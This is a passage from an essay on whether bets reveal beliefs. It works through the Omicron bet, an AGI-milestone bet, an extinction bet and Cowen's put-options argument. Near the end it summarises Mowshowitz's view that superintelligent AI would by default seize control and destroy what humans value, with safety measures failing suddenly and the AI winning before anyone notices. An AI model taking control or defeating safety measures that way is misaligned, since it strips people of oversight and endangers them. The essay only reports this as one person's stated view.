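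Some of these refusals may come from suspicion. One reader of Neville's story, following "bet or update", would refuse a coin flip at slightly favourable odds because anyone offering it probably knows something about the coin. The same reader would happily accept if a trustworthy website generated the result.

### Bets as insurance

Noah Smith objected that a bet's risk depends on everything else the bettor owns. *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, a LessWrong post, quotes his argument, and a reader there gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. If they existed, his life's work would be vindicated and he wouldn't mind losing the bet, and if they didn't, winning would be a small comfort. By the same logic, an employee who is confident that her company will survive might refuse to bet on its survival because her salary already depends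 on it.

Tabarrok replied on Marginal Revolution that most bets are hard to offset with other holdings. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and there is no financial market for hedging that. Caplan replied on Bet On It that ordinary people keep their decisions in separate compartments, so when they bet on inflation, they think about inflation and not about their pensions.

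Rabin's argument also weakens Smith's objection. If a $50 loss hardly changes how much Ana values a dollar, then a $50 bet can't do much to insure her salary or add to the risk she already bears. Cowen saw a different problem with small bets. On Marginal Revolution, he compared them to sports loyalties, because people can make them to express an attitude without disturbing their finances. On that view, someone might refuse a small bet because they don't want to support that side.

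In *Some points on betting*, Eli Dourado accepted that people might have good reasons not to take on more risk. But he thought the prospect of winning should often outweigh those reasons, so a refusal "still has informational content".

### People who dislike betting

The economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib in December 2024 why he doesn't bet on the ideas in his blog posts. If he won $50 from a friend, he would feel bad for the friend. A stranger might not pay after losing, but Sumner knows that he himself would, which "tilts the bet in their favor". If he won a bet against someone famous, hostile readers would bombard him with more offers. A large bet would involve his wife's money as well as his own.

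Sumner adds that he has no ethical objection to betting, though some people do. One reader of *Kelly Bet or Update?* asked whether you would feel good about taking all the money of flat-earthers willing to bankrupt themselves betting on where the moon will be next week.

Before the 2024 presidential election, Sumner had written that Trump had a 50% chance of winning the popular vote, while market prices, as he remembers them, implied 25–30%. At 30 cents for a ticket paying $1, he could expect to gain $67 for every $100 he staked. He didn't bet, because he didn't want the hassle of learning how the markets worked and opening an account. If we take him at his word, his k for a $100 bet was more than $67, and no one could have worked out his credence from his refusal.

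A refusal is evidence of disbelief only if the person would have been more likely to accept had they believed the claim. Sumner would have refused either way, so his refusal isn't evidence of disbelief. Caplan would disagree, having written on Econlib (2021) that people who never agree to bet are aware, "deep down", that they have no real grasp of their subject. A refusal from Caplan himself would reveal much more, because he often bets and expected that month to win his 22nd out of 22.

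## Bets on Omicron and on AI

In December 2021, Mowshowitz thought there was a 70% chance that the Omicron variant of COVID-19 would sweep through the United States by March and more or less end the pandemic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the chance was 50%. He had heard several predictions of one last huge wave, and none had come true. He offered Mowshowitz a bet, and they worked out the terms over a few emails.

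### A bet against a professional

In *Bet with Zvi about Omicron*, Karnofsky promised to pay Mowshowitz $40 if at least 75% of US Covid cases from January 2022 through February 2023 came in the first two months. Otherwise, Mowshowitz would pay him $60. If the result depended on whether to count cases from a later strain, neither would pay.

These are the terms Ben offered Ana on rain, which break even at 60%. Mowshowitz put the probability at 70% and Karnofsky at 50%, so each could expect to gain $10, as Ana could.

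Karnofsky had updated before he bet. He wrote that his credence would have been lower than 50% if he hadn't known what Mowshowitz thought, though he didn't say how much lower. If it would otherwise have been 30%, he had moved halfway to Mowshowitz's view. But since Karnofsky made the offer, "bet or update" applied to Mowshowitz, who had to accept or lower his credence to 60% or less. The offer gave him little reason to lower it, because he already knew Karnofsky's argument. His answer was that the forces behind this wave were too strong for changes in people's behaviour to stop it.

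Karnofsky called his side of the bet "completely insane" in many ways. Mowshowitz had written a huge amount about COVID-19, most of his professional work involved betting markets, and he had heard the argument against his view. Karnofsky had done much less work. When Mowshowitz sent him a spreadsheet, he glanced at it, couldn't easily follow it, and objected that the same formula ran all the way down the key column. He told his readers they might want to assume Mowshowitz was right. He bet anyway, because he couldn't shake the view that 70% was too high.

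Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had drawn the opposite lesson from Mowshowitz's skill and vowed in *Mantic Monday* never to bet against him on anything. Mowshowitz had once won a bet with him about which restaurant Alexander would eat at, without knowing anything about his tastes in food. Under "bet or update", someone who will never bet against Mowshowitz at any odds has to adopt his credence on every question Mowshowitz is willing to bet on, including this one.

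Karnofsky won, and Mowshowitz conceded on his blog. The question *Will Holden win his Bet with Zvi about Omicron* (2022), on the forecasting site Metaculus, also resolved in Karnofsky's favour. One result is weak evidence about who had the better credence, as Karnofsky said before he won. Suppose you thought the right credence for Mowshowitz's side was equally likely to be 50% or 70%. Karnofsky's win had a 50% chance on the first view and a 30% chance on the second, so it should raise your confidence in the first from 50% to 62.5%.

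The bet's terms may also not have matched the belief behind it. Mowshowitz would win only if the year from March 2022 had at most one-third as many cases as the two months before. In *Fun exercise* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader gave Karnofsky an 80% chance of winning, Mowshowitz a 5% chance, and the bet a 15% chance of being void. After another reader replied that Mowshowitz had surely thought of this, the first raised the 5% to about 20%. The first reader suspected that Mowshowitz had taken his 70% from the broad claim and applied it to terms that were much harder to meet. For example, Omicron could have caused the largest and last wave, but Mowshowitz would not have won if only half of the cases came before March.

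Mowshowitz explained this differently, saying that a lot had depended on what counted as Omicron. The reader wasn't persuaded, because treating Omicron's subvariants as new strains would mainly have made the bet more likely to be void. If the reader was right, Mowshowitz's acceptance of the bet revealed his credence in a claim close to the one he was betting on.

If Mowshowitz had declined at once, he might only have thought that an expected gain of $10 wasn't worth writing several emails. Once he had written them, that reason was gone, and refusing would have suggested that he put his chance of winning under the exact terms at no more than about 60%.

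In another Omicron exchange on LessWrong, a commenter offered to risk $100 against a writer's $200 that Omicron would not make up more than half of US samples on any day up to 1 March. The writer would break even if the chance of Omicron passing that threshold in time was about 67%. They declined, replying that this was very close to their own figure, which was 70% "eventually", and that they weren't confident in it. A deadline can easily lower a credence by three points, so this refusal didn't require a change of mind.

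### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a post claimed there was a greater than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI researchers, thought this badly overstated. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive soon. They listed seven milestones:

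- A model, or several working together, scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in APPS with its first answer.
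- An AI wins a gold medal under the rules of a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- A robot washes dishes, unloads them from a dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, reliably and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these milestones had been reached by the deadline. Takers could bet at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026, or risk $3 to win $1 with a deadline of 1 January 2030. To expect a profit, they needed a credence above 50% that at least two milestones would be reached by the first date, or above 75% for the second.

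Two people took the bet. One reader accepted half of the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. The original post's author, who had by then retracted the post, said they would take the 2026 version. However, only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely in the future they had imagined. They thought an AI could become dangerous through its skill at software engineering while still being poor at driving and handling dishes.

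Several readers objected that the bet didn't test the claim it was meant to answer. The post put the probability of dangerous AI at about 30%, and someone could agree without being 75% sure of two milestones by 2030. One reader roughly agreed with the post but wouldn't take the bet. The reply was that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI so soon should think them much more likely than 30%. That's true, but how much more depends on how someone expects AI to develop. Refusing the 2030 bet showed only that a person's credence in two milestones was below about 75%, or that they had better uses for the money.

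Readers might well have had better uses for the money. Even a reader certain of winning would have locked up $3,000 for nearly eight years to gain $1,000, a return of less than 4% a year. The offer allowed a series of two-year contracts instead, to make the long wait less of a problem. Some readers added that money would be worth little to them if AI turned out as badly as they feared.

Barnett said in November 2022 that he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu did so that December, two years before the earlier deadline. In a retrospective, Barnett wrote that the bet had been really bad even for someone who thought AGI was a long way off. He had examined each milestone more carefully and found, for example, that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, not 20% as he had thought. A score of 80% therefore didn't indicate great competence, and the trend pointed to more than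 90% within a few years.

He was surprised that more people hadn't taken the bet, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were poor. But readers who didn't know them had reason to be wary of two researchers who had written such detailed terms. If those readers had applied the lesson of Ben's covered coin, they would have refused the bet, which in this case would have cost them money. The shortage of takers was therefore weak evidence that people doubted AI would progress quickly.

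Losing didn't oblige Barnett to expect AGI soon, either. He had defended the offer by saying there was a huge gap between doing well on a few benchmarks and transforming the economy. He had already moved towards shorter timelines months before he wrote the retrospective. He also found it "really damn hard" to write good concrete bets about when AGI will arrive.

### Paying before the end of the world

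Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, so when people bet on whether it will happen, the one who expects survival usually pays first. Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid in advance, and Yudkowsky owes him a larger sum if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

Vasco Grilo, who had given most of his donations to a fund that supports AI safety work, copied the idea on a larger scale. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes paying €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Grilo can take the money himself or name an organisation to receive it, and prefers an animal welfare charity.

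Grilo compared the bet with leaving his money in shares. At 5% a year after inflation, €10,000 in shares would grow to about €12,000 over the bet's 3.67 years (1.05^3.67 ≈ 1.20). Full repayment of the bet would double the €10,000, so to match shares he needed to expect at least 1.20 / 2 = 60% of the repayment, after allowing for the risk that everyone dies and the risk that the other side doesn't pay. He expected to get 90%, or €18,000 on average.

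He put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million, but his side of the bet also makes sense for people who are far more worried. Someone 90% sure that Colbourn would pay if he survived should accept whenever they put the chance of survival above 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%, so they could think there was a 30% chance of everyone dying by the end of 2027 and still expect to profit. Someone who thought extinction almost impossible might refuse just because they didn't trust Colbourn to pay.

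Colbourn's side of the bet is no easier to interpret. He thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom. In the comments, he gave himself a 50% chance of never having to repay the €20,000, so he expected to repay €10,000 on average, the same amount PauseAI received. But doubling over 3.67 years is about 21% annual interest above inflation. One commenter pointed out that Colbourn could instead borrow €10,000 and repay about €15,000 after four years. Extinction would also prevent repayment of a bank loan, so even a person who was 90% sure of it should refuse Colbourn's side if they could get an ordinary loan on those terms.

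Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could have borrowed against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year and would have owed about €14,200 at the end, but the rate could have risen and he might have lost his collateral. He said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the danger. Because the attention was worth something to him, the price he accepted makes the bet look better as a wager than it was.

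Another difficulty is whether Grilo could trust Colbourn to repay the money. If Colbourn set aside €20,000 to guarantee repayment, he would have tied up twice what Grilo gave, and might as well have donated €10,000 of it to PauseAI himself. If he spent it all, Grilo would have to hope that he could earn it back. Colbourn was willing to bet up to $250,000 with other people, but struggled to find a way to guarantee payment. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. Another reader worried that someone who expected the world to end would rather spend the money on preventing it than keep it for a creditor. Colbourn rejected that attitude, saying that burning what people share for short-term gain had caused the danger.

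The bet is still open, and Colbourn owes nothing until January 2028.

### The missing put options

Tyler Cowen had once suggested that people's portfolios are their real bets. In August 2026, he applied this idea to AI in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Cowen, 2026), arguing that people who fear an AI catastrophe should buy put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the market falls. Cowen recommended puts that are far "out of the money", meaning that their fixed price is well below the current one, because they are cheap and pay only in a crash. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and investing the rest of one's money as usual. Few worried people do this, and he took it as a sign that, "deep down", they don't expect things to be so bad.

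Cowen was answering the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. Betting against the market would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) made a similar point, writing that people worried about AI have mostly given him bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this might lead to extinction, and the first belief matters more to an investor.

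Cowen dismisses such purchases as easy bets, because someone who buys shares for the wrong reasons can still earn a normal return. This is a fair objection to buying Nvidia shares. But some of the people Yglesias describes recommend out-of-the-money call options on index funds, which pay only if the market rises a long way. The buyer can lose the whole price, so these bets carry the kind of risk that Cowen asks for. The buyer is betting that AI will be powerful, but not necessarily that it will be deadly.

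Cowen's better argument is that many, and perhaps almost all, bad scenarios include a period of alarm in which share prices fall and people can sell their puts. Suppose a put costs $5,000 and returns $100,000 if the market crashes within a year, so it breaks even at a 5% chance of a crash. A buyer sees a 4% chance of an ordinary crash that year and a further 2% chance of an AI catastrophe. If four-fifths of those catastrophes would come with a crash early enough to cash in, the total chance of a payout is 5.6%, and the buyer can expect to gain $600. If only one-fifth would, the chance is 4.4%, and the buyer can expect to lose $600. Two people who are equally afraid of AI can therefore disagree about whether to buy the put because they expect the disaster to unfold differently.

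Cowen would add that puts are insurance, so it can make sense to lose a little on them on average. That works for someone who would live long enough after the crash to need the money, or who could spend it on making the worst outcome less likely. It works less well when the danger may be many years away and the buyer has to keep buying the insurance. One fund that holds contracts on future market volatility, another way of insuring against a crash, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. The crash at the start of the pandemic brought it back only to its 2017 level.

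Mowshowitz had argued with Cowen about the danger itself in March 2023. He expected great benefits from systems like GPT-4, then the leading model, but thought that AI much more intelligent than humans would by default take control of the future and destroy what humans value. He gave substantial weight to scenarios in which an AI wins before anyone knows there is a fight, and expected safety measures that worked on weaker systems to fail suddenly at the worst moment. He was not discussing put options, but someone with these views could decline Cowen's trade without doubting the danger, because they would expect good years for shares and perhaps no warning before the end.

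Not buying puts would be better evidence of weak belief if the person already trades options and expects a slow, visible slide into disaster. For most other people, it is very weak evidence. One reply to the challenge is to ask whether people who worried about nuclear war were hypocrites if they didn't rearrange their finances around it.

Another proposal, from LessWrong, is to bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres. A worried person could bet that the moratorium will pass. If it passes, they win money that they are more likely to live to enjoy. If it fails, they lose money that they expect to have less time to spend. The other side only needs a view on whether the moratorium will pass, not on extinction, and whoever wins can collect as with any ordinary bet.

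The price would be hard to interpret, though, for the same reason as in the market on Ether that paid out in Ether. Suppose a woman thinks a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it did. She should pay up to (2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 33 cents, for a ticket that returns $1 if it passes. An observer who took that price for her credence would think she gave the moratorium a 33% chance.

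It's also unclear whether money would always be worth more after a moratorium. One reader pointed out that money for AI safety might matter most if a law barely passed or narrowly failed, and much less if the problem was already solved or hopeless. Another noted that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives the person on the other side a $100 incentive to block it. Someone worried about AI might refuse the bet for that reason alone and give the $100 to the campaign for the law instead.
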